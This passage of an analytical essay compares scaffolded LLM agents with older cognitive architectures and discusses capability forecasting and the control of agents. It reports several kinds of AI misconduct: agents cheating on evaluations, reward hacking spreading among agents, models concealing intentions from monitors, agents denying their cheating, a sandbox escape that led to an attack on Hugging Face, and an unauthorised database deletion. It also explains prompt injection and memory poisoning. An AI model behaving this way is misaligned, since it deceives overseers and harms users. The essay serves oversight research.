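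Wray and colleagues also predicted that a version of Soar's utility problem would follow. It has, but with a different mechanism. A Soar rule always fires when its conditions match, so a large collection of rules slows matching. An LLM agent with many skills may instead fail to open the right one. *Skill-Use* (2026) placed one useful skill among up to 29 irrelevant ones. Performance dropped between one skill and ten, mostly because the models used no skill rather than the wrong one, and then changed little. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found that performance kept declining as libraries grew, and that hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely reversed the decline. The results for larger libraries differ, perhaps because *Skill-Use* stopped at 30 skills and chose the irrelevant ones at random, which makes them easier to tell apart from the useful one.

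Removing broken and duplicate skills from an agent's library may help. In *SkillOps* (2026), a system that does this succeeded on 80.5 percent of tasks with a library of 2,000 skills, more than 31 points ahead of the next best method. But the experimenters lowered the library's quality as they enlarged it, so the result is better evidence of the effects of neglect than of size.

### Where the comparison breaks down

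An LLM is a broad learned system, and treating it as one more module leads to mistakes. Designers of earlier systems joined narrow parts because they had no other way to get a wide range of abilities. Shakey's vision routines, for example, could do nothing useful until someone connected them to a planner. An LLM can answer questions on thousands of subjects without a scaffold. The scaffold mainly adds memory, current information and ways to act, so a poorly integrated LLM agent may still be quite useful, whereas a poorly integrated older system could do almost nothing.

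The division of labour is also less firm in LLM agents than in older architectures. Hearsay-II's syllable module could not take over the grammar module's work, but an LLM asked only to check a plan may rewrite it or reinterpret the task. Wray and colleagues describe this as a mixing of content and control. Most older architectures fixed the order of processing in advance, while an LLM's output can both supply an answer and determine the next step. Wray and colleagues expect this to lead to new designs, such as having a model review each of its own responses. But the model is as fallible when it reviews as when it writes, so in principle every review needs its own review.

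Hearsay-II's team could swap one module and see what changed. This is harder in an LLM agent, where the same model often plans, acts, summarises and checks. A new version of that model changes how it does all four jobs, and a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

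## What the record implies for capability forecasts

A forecaster could draw three conflicting conclusions from this history:

- Integration slows progress, because it takes years to make improved parts work as one system.
- Scaffolds add capability quickly and cheaply, so a model can become much more useful after its training ends.
- Stronger models make scaffolds matter less, so a forecast can concentrate on the models.

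The older projects are weak evidence that integration is slow. Although 21 years passed between the start of the Autonomous Land Vehicle and Stanley's race, the ALV's main problem was a weak component, its image processing, and not a failure to join good ones. The conflicting advice from Pilot's Associate is a better example of an integration problem, though that system had weak components too. Software companies and AI laboratories in 2026 provide better evidence, since some of the parts they use have clearly improved.

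### Gains without retraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early case that scaffolds and similar techniques are a cheap source of progress. They reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training run, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and methods of choosing among several answers. Researchers had tested these on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit:

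compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Suppose a model scores 60 percent alone and 70 percent with a search tool. If a model trained with five times as much computation scores 70 percent without the tool, the tool's gain is 5.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. LATS, for example, is a scaffold that explores possible actions as branches of a tree. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, which puts the gain above 10. LATS needed no extra training, but it took much more computation to run. It could try five options at each of eight levels and call the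 model twice for each option, for a total of 80 calls.

These estimates are now out of date, and they were never strong evidence about scaffolds in particular. Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' results, and they had too little data to estimate a gain for two of the three kinds of scaffold in their summary. A gain of 10 on short programming problems is also less useful than ten times more training, which helps with almost everything. Some of these techniques have since moved into training, so a forecaster who added the 2023 gains to the trend in model capabilities would count some of those gains twice.

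Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for similar gains in newer data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models in various scaffolds. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so this switch would be worth two years of progress. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the model did.

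Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass, and they had Claude run it. Most of their comparisons set one general scaffold against others that may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks. If the general scaffold is a poor one, the hundredfold saving is partly due to that. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and reading files, switching away from the general scaffold helped some models and harmed others.

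### One model in several scaffolds

METR, which tests AI agents, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR checked whether commercial scaffolds lengthen this horizon. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where separate calls to the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals before each step.

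METR then redrew its sample of tasks many times to see how much the result depended on the choice of tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

This is good evidence that expensive scaffolds don't greatly extend what a capable model can do alone. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The test also compared working scaffolds with one another, so it didn't measure how the models would do without one.

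Claude Code and Codex also ran without a user, although people normally check in on them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, when nobody was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical use came from these two scaffolds and that METR's measurements miss it. The post and the measurements could both be right, because a scaffold may make it much easier for a person to direct a model without enabling the model to do longer tasks alone. A reply from METR's side in the post's discussion acknowledges a separate problem, that METR had too few long tasks to measure even Opus 4.6 accurately. Repeating the comparison with current models would require a harder set of tasks.

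*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) directly tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. It ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that wrote a plan before acting, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace preregistered the prediction that the gap between the best and worst scaffold would be smaller for stronger models.

On the easier questions this was roughly true. The gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5. On the harder questions, the gaps were 20, 14, 17 and 6 points, in the same order. But a software fault had ended about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds. Without those runs, its gap on the harder questions rose to 28 points, and ReAct came last.

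That gap may have been larger because ReAct had a different web tool from the other scaffolds and because Starace, like Hu and colleagues on ProgramBench, left the models' built-in reasoning off. The result is still evidence against a general rule that better models need less scaffolding.

Google's practice also fits that rule poorly. Sequoia Capital's interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* is subtitled "Why the Model Eats the Harness", but in it Kilpatrick describes how the harness from Google's coding product, Antigravity, will also run agents in Search and the Gemini app. One general scaffold may replace many specialized ones and still be important.

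The strongest recent evidence for relying on the model comes from mathematics. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So it did original research without a person guiding it step by step.

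One prompt can lead to many calls to the model, though, so the number of prompts doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. The model also made reported progress on only about 9 percent of the problems. A success rate that low would be unacceptable for an agent that books flights or deletes files, but it matters less in mathematics than in most work because people can discard failed attempts and software can check many of the proofs. About 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

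### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task, if mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent.

The agent could also have a check that catches 90 percent of mistakes and never rejects a correct step. Whenever the check catches a mistake, the agent does the step again.

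| Success per step | 100 steps, no recovery | 100 steps, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Under 0.01% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 59% |
| 98% | 13% | 82% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

At 99 percent accuracy per step, the agent makes a mistake on one step in 100. The check misses a tenth of these, which leaves about one uncorrected mistake in 1,000 steps. Adding the check therefore helps as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

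The table also shows how a small gain in one component can look like a sudden jump. A model that improves from 98 to 99.9 percent gains less than two points on a test of single steps. On the 100-step task without recovery, its success rate rises from 13 to 90 percent. Someone who saw only the finished tasks might think the model had acquired a new ability. (Stanley's record is similar. With random failures every 20 miles on average, as in July 2005, it would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of covering the 132-mile course without one. With failures every 418 miles, the chance would have been 73 percent.)

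Time horizons grow more smoothly. In this simple model, an agent with 99 percent success per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and an agent with 99.9 percent has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, this task length doubles at about the same intervals, so time horizons can grow steadily while success on a task of fixed length rises abruptly.

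The arithmetic also helps explain why studies disagree about whether scaffolds still matter. The check adds 69 points at 98 percent success per step but only 9 points at 99.9 percent, so it helps the stronger model less. But if people give the stronger model tasks of 1,000 steps, it finishes 37 percent of them without the check and 90 percent with it. Scaffolds may therefore matter as much as before if tasks get longer as models improve.

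Voting is another form of error correction. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the agent company Lyzr, 2026) proposes having several models do each step and taking the majority's answer. If five models each have a 5 percent chance of error, at least three will be wrong on the same step only about 0.12 percent of the time. This would raise the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right from 0.6 to 89 percent.

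That calculation assumes independent errors. If every model fails on the same 1 percent of steps, success per step can't rise above 99 percent, and success on the 100-step task can't rise above 37 percent. A check that uses information from outside the models, such as a program's tests, can catch mistakes that all the models make.

In real tasks, some mistakes do no harm, some steps are much harder than others, and agents often notice an error later and repair it. Starace found that the planning scaffolds recovered from errors more often than ReAct on the harder questions. The calculation without recovery is therefore too pessimistic for most coding tasks, but it is reasonable when a mistake can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

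### Goertzel's ten components

Ben Goertzel leads OpenCog, a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from several memory systems and learning processes. He has a more radical explanation of why integrated systems may show little progress for a long time. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) begin with the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together, which they call cognitive synergy. In their illustration, a system with all ten necessary components reaches human level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything.

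They also make the stronger assumption that for any particular task, some much simpler program will do better than the six components. They find this plausible because a component that has to work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. If they are right, every test of partial progress will favour specialised programs over an unfinished general one. They conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results.

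Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they have proved nothing. A sound design and a hopeless one would produce the same poor results during development, so a funder can't use those results to determine which one she is paying for.

Researchers could still test parts of the claim by removing components from a working system one at a time, then in pairs. If the components depend on one another as Goertzel and Wigmore suggest, removing two together should often reduce performance by much more than the sum of the separate losses. Experiments that removed other components from LLM agents but kept the LLM have mostly found gradual losses, as when Generative Agents ran without reflections and then without plans as well. But few of these experiments tested every combination of components, and Goertzel could answer that none of the systems was close to complete.

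A developer could also predict which missing component will produce a jump in capability and how large the jump will be. If she added the component and capability didn't improve, that would count against her design. Measuring abilities separately would help with this test. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a 2026 proposal, lists human cognitive abilities and describes a way to compare AI systems with people on each, which could show whether one weak ability is holding back the rest.

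LLMs are evidence against the stronger assumption. Goertzel and Wigmore's examples of tests that a specialised program might pass included answering questions about a story and completing the primary school reading curriculum. LLMs can do well at both kinds of task without being designed for either, and they were useful for many other jobs before anyone gave them lasting memory. Goertzel could say that he meant a different kind of system, but then his claim applies only to some designs and is no reason to expect a long quiet period in AI as a whole.

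Because errors compound over many steps, a single weak component can make a system fail nearly every long task until that component improves. A forecaster can check for this by measuring success on single steps, which should improve well before success on whole tasks does. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect a jump in whole-task success.

### Faster parts in software and AI research

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

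A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 percent of the original time, which allows 30 percent more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 percent. The real explanation may be different, since more coding activity doesn't always mean more useful code. Either way, a forecast based on coding activity would have greatly overestimated the number of products.

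AI research has a similar gap between single abilities and whole projects. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the results reflect the choices and conclusions more than programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

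*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of a whole research project. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results cover only one human technique, so they can't establish a general limit. But they do show that an agent can be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still fall well short on a complete project.

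Google DeepMind has given two apparently different accounts of its own research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating some components of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

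The meaning of the term explains part of the difference. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. A few days earlier, Kavukcuoglu had said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away, although agents now controlled some of the lab's computing budget and ran their own experiments (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). AI can help with much of the research without making the whole process much faster. Still, a "major factor" is hard to reconcile with "no significant acceleration" unless much changed in a few weeks. The October finding is better evidence about the pace up to then, because the lab compared its progress with a capability index that had risen at a steady rate.

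The 88 percent figure measures how often people contributed to a change, not how much of their time the work took. A person who approves a plan in one sentence counts as contributing, and so does a person who rewrites half the code.

Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation that found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

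The two laboratories may differ in how they use AI, or in how they and METR measured progress. At the low end of METR's interval, the disagreement would be fairly small. People also still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November. If those decisions take a fixed amount of time, they will limit the speed-up just as the rest of the work limits software releases. If AI takes them over, the limit will move or disappear, so the present gap between AI's effect on parts of the work and its effect on the whole is a poor basis for predicting that progress will stay slow.

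### What a forecast should specify

A prediction that "AI agents will be able to do a day's programming" could turn out true and false at once, because it leaves out most of what determines the result. A useful forecast should specify five things:

- The model, including its version and whether its built-in reasoning is switched on.
- The scaffold, either by name or as the best one available on the date of the test. Starace cites work by Ndzomga in which models kept roughly the same ranking across scaffolds, but Gundlach and colleagues found substantial reordering on most benchmarks, so even a forecast about which model will lead needs this detail.
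- The budget in tokens, money, time and number of attempts. LATS looks much less impressive to someone who has to pay for 80 calls.
- The task, how someone will judge it, and the success rate that counts. With 99 percent success per step and no recovery, an agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps but a 90 percent chance of finishing only 10.
- The human help allowed, from a single request to regular corrections, and who checks the result.

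For example, a forecaster might predict that by December 2027 the best model on public sale, running in OpenCode with $100 and one attempt per task, will fix 80 percent of a new set of bugs that each take a professional programmer a full day. The agent would get no human input after the first request, and each fix would have to pass hidden tests. If the agent fell short of 80 percent, researchers could repeat the test with a different scaffold, a larger budget or a programmer answering its questions to find out which change helped.

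## Keeping systems of many parts controllable

When an agent works for a day without human input, people control it only if they can find out what it is trying to do and stop it without its cooperation. Scaffolded LLM agents seem to have an advantage because they keep goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences that anyone with access can read. How much this helps depends on whether those sentences determine what the agent does, whether anyone can read enough of them, and whether they stay readable as developers train new models.

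### The argument from readable goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents are easier to align with human intentions than systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward. In one of their examples, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. With a language agent, the developer can write the instruction in English, and the LLM has enough common sense to rule out flipping the brick.

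Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. Agents that learned to open chests in a game with few keys kept collecting keys when there were more than they needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to stop when it has enough, because it can reason about what keys are for. They also point out that a language agent's goals and plans are written as sentences, and the scaffold determines the role each sentence plays, whereas goals in a network's weights are hard to read. An overseer, or even a less capable AI system, could search those sentences for plans to gain power.

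They apply the argument to an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities to get about a 10 percent chance that artificial general intelligence leads to catastrophe through loss of human control. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower three of the four, in a modest version and a bold one:

| Step, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Modest version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|---|
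| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The two versions differ by a factor of nearly 40, and no measurement favours either. The reductions illustrate the argument but don't support it. The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse. Yum objects that aligning AI systems may make people less safe overall, because malicious actors can use those systems too. Kirk-Giannini points out in reply that the original claim was only about losing control.

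In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd (2023) proposes writing ethical goals alongside an agent's practical ones and returning them to the context window often enough to guide the agent. The system would check its plans against these goals and call in a person if a plan might violate them, change them or remove the agent from human control. Herd thinks leaving that judgement entirely to the agent would be a mistake. He also notes a conflict in the proposal, since an agent that aims to keep its goals stable has a reason to stop a user from inspecting and changing them.

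Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* relies less on reading goals. It proposes getting broad abilities from many AI services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, instead of from one agent with open-ended goals. For example, planning beyond the contract would do little to help a service translate it.

The fault-finding system in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* has a similar division of work, although its purpose is accuracy. An LLM examines one component of a computer system at a time and labels it healthy, the origin of the fault or only a symptom. Ordinary code chooses what to examine next, decides when to stop and adds every label to a permanent log. The LLM can request data but can't run code. This design scored seven times as high on average as ReAct agents on a measure of reaching the right diagnosis in most of several repeated runs. So a narrow role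 for the LLM doesn't always make a system less useful, though fault-finding suits this approach unusually well because the code can follow a map of which components depend on which.

### Whether the text drives behaviour

Written instructions influence agents but don't fully control them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more in response to the instructions. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches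 to probing the test's infrastructure.

A model can also write down a rule and then break it. When the UK's AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Someone who read only those concerns would have predicted the wrong action. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

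Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the LLM inside an agent might secretly pursue its own goals. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the LLM that its output drives an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. That premise reasonably described Generative Agents, but it no longer holds, because current scaffolds describe the agent's tools in the prompt and developers train models specifically to use them.

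Their other reply has held up better. An LLM's weights don't change while an agent runs, so the LLM could carry out a long-term plan only by storing something in the agent's memory, where people could find it. This argument assumes that the stored text means what it appears to mean.

### Explaining a decision afterwards

W. Lewis Johnson built an explanation program called Debrief for the Soar pilots in the 1990s. To explain a pilot's decision, Debrief recalled the situation in which the pilot had made it and replayed the decision with parts of that situation changed.

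Suppose a pilot broke off an attack when it was low on fuel and had just detected a second enemy aircraft. Debrief could replay the decision without the second aircraft. If the pilot still broke off, and continued the attack only in a replay where it had more fuel, then fuel was the reason. This works because the same rules make both the original and the replayed decisions. Replaying a decision can't show that the rules were good, and it requires an accurate record of the situation.

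An LLM can produce a fluent explanation without any such replay. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected these explanations to be reliable, meaning that the pros and cons GPT-4 listed for a plan would match how it would change the plan in other circumstances. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 justified wrong answers that the prompt had suggested, without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make these errors when they tried it. But an agent that reads emails and web pages is constantly receiving text from people who want to influence it.

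In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested later models with something close to Debrief's method. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing about it. Leaving out steps would be harder in a task that the model can't do without notes. The experiment still shows that reasoning text can omit what decided the answer.

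Asking an agent about its behaviour afterwards is even less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models AISI tested would not admit to cheating when asked. An investigator should therefore start from what the agent wrote and did at the time, and replay important decisions several times, since an LLM's output varies from run to run.

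### Reading millions of words

Herd expected capable agents to produce transcripts far too long for people to read, and overseers now use LLMs to read them. AISI had a monitor read all of each agent's reasoning and actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already found. Because the monitor could still miss cases, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every successful cheat that its transcript reviewer reported, but this could not reveal cheats the reviewer had missed.

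A monitor can save a lot of reading even if it makes mistakes. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs in a day and cheat in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the cheating and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest runs would send reviewers 90 real cases and 198 false alarms. Reviewers would read 288 transcripts instead of 10,000, and the monitor would miss 10 cheating runs.

Some mistakes can't be detected from a transcript alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a citation with a plausible title, journal and year. The text looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a monitor that reads only the text can't always be right, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. At least one monitor has to search the literature. The household robot that reported success after failing to swap two objects needed a similar check of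 the shelves.

The evidence about what transcripts reveal is somewhat encouraging. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a catalogue of known incidents would probably not include one in which the agent successfully erased the evidence.

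### Whether training keeps the text readable

Herd worried that training on human feedback might push models to hide meaning in ordinary-looking text. In 2025, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed a simpler way to lose readability. They had a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks, and this worked well at first. When they also penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

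Developers can avoid this pressure by not rewarding or penalising the reasoning text, though that means leaving some ugly reasoning uncorrected. Herd noted that the expense of calling an LLM might also push developers towards systems that do their main processing in something other than natural language. A scaffold could still store plans in English, but people reading them would learn less about how the agent arrived at them. Even readable reasoning helps only people who have access to it, and Codex's scaffold, for example, receives much of its model's reasoning in encrypted form.

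### Safe modules in an unsafe system

Suppose overseers could read everything and found nothing wrong with any module. The system could still do harm. A company might divide the care of its project files among three modules:

- The cleaner may delete a file that nobody has opened for a year, once it has approval.
- The approver allows a deletion if a backup exists, because someone can then restore the file.
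- The backup module copies every project file each night. To save space, it also removes its copy of any file that is no longer in the project folder.

On Monday afternoon the cleaner requests permission to delete an old contract. The approver finds a copy in Sunday night's backup and allows the deletion. On Monday night the backup module no longer finds the contract in the folder, so it removes the backup copy, and the contract is permanently lost.

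Every module followed its specification, so testing each one alone would have found no fault. The company needed a rule for the whole system, for example that people can restore any deleted file for 90 days. Something like the plan and goal graph could have exposed the conflict, but only if a developer had entered that rule as a goal. Drexler's proposal would not have saved the contract, because these modules are already bounded services, but it would make the cause easier to find, since someone can follow a file through three short specifications.

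LLM agents add another difficulty because they can change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see their teammates' submissions, some of which passed an automated check by cheating. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated.

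The effect carried over to a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy. There, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

A developer who tested these agents separately would therefore have badly underestimated how often a team of them cheats. Rejecting bad work is also not enough if the other agents can still read it. A scaffold could hide each submission from the other agents until it passes review, but this slows the team and doesn't stop cheats the reviewer misses.

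### Controls outside the model

Ordinary code can enforce some limits whatever text the model generates. Each of these controls has a cost and leaves some risks open:

| Control | What it guarantees if it works | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions for each tool | Calls outside the permitted set do not run | The agent can't do useful work that nobody foresaw | Harmful uses of permitted calls |
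| Approval before irreversible acts | The act waits for someone's decision | Delay and human attention | Careless approvals; acts that only seem reversible |
| Separating instructions from data | Outside text can't give the agent new commands | Tasks where a message should determine the next step | False information in the data |
| Protected storage for standing instructions | The instruction is in every prompt | Space in the prompt; a person has to keep it current | The model may not follow it |
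| A log the agent can't edit | A record of every call and result | Storage, and private data in the log | Harm that occurs before anyone reads it |
| An independent stop | The agent makes no further calls | Half-finished work | Effects already under way |

In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to tidy her inbox but not to delete anything until she approves, and context compaction can lose that instruction. The scaffold could give the agent tools to read and label messages but withhold the delete tool until she approves. Her condition would then hold even if it disappeared from the prompt. The agent could still mislabel an urgent message as a newsletter, because it has permission to label messages.

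In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang describes a company's test of a fixed policy applied when models call tools. The experimenters told five frontier models to cheat, and the policy cut successful cheats by roughly 79 percent, though about a fifth still got through. The figure doesn't measure how much legitimate work the policy blocked, so a policy that refused every tool call would score 100 percent.

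The guarantee depends on the software that enforces it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped the sandbox that was supposed to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

Approval takes more of a person's time, so it matters how often the agent has to wait for it. Li and colleagues derive the longest stretch of work between two checks from the chance *p* that the agent gets each step right and the chance *τ* that the whole stretch should be right:

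L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right needs a check every 13 steps to have about an even chance of making no errors between checks. If it gets 99.9 percent right, it needs a check every 105 steps to have a 90 percent chance.

Their illustration also shows why a regular schedule of checks isn't enough. In a task of 100 steps, with a check every 13 steps that corrects 99 percent of the faulty work it receives, the chance that at least one check fails is no more than 3.8 percent. With a single check at the end, it is just under 1 percent. But the lower figure assumes that a reviewer can repair 100 steps as reliably as 13, and some damage is beyond repair by then. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation. A check has to come before an act like that, even if none is scheduled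 at that point.

Separating instructions from data protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in something the agent will read. For example, an attacker might send the user an email that contains a command to forward their latest invoice to a stranger. In CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from the emails but can't call any tools. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can stop the invoice from going to an address the user never authorised.

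With these protections, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. It can't detect a wrong amount in an invoice. It is also poorly suited to requests such as "do what Kim asks in her email", where the instructions come from the email itself.

The same separation has to apply to memory. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant a false memory in one ordinary session and have it take effect much later, when filtering the current prompt no longer helps. So the system must keep the user's condition about deletion safe from compaction and also prevent the agent from changing it. Ding and colleagues describe rollback, which undoes the effects of a bad memory, as the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Rollback depends on a log that links each action to the memories that influenced it.

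The stop should work like Stanley's wireless emergency stop, which could halt the car whatever the driving software was doing. For an LLM agent, this can mean a separate program that ends the process and cancels its passwords and access tokens. In a team of agents, it also has to stop any helper agents that the others have started. It can't recall an email that has already been sent, and a person or a monitoring program has to detect the problem in time to use it.

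### Cheating rates in December 2026

The choice of model still matters when a system has outside controls. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its own measurements of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

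| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, and rates can differ widely even within one company, as they do for the two Gemini models. A low rate of cheating doesn't make a model safe in other ways. The ranking for resistance to prompt injection looked quite different, with Google's newest models among the strongest.

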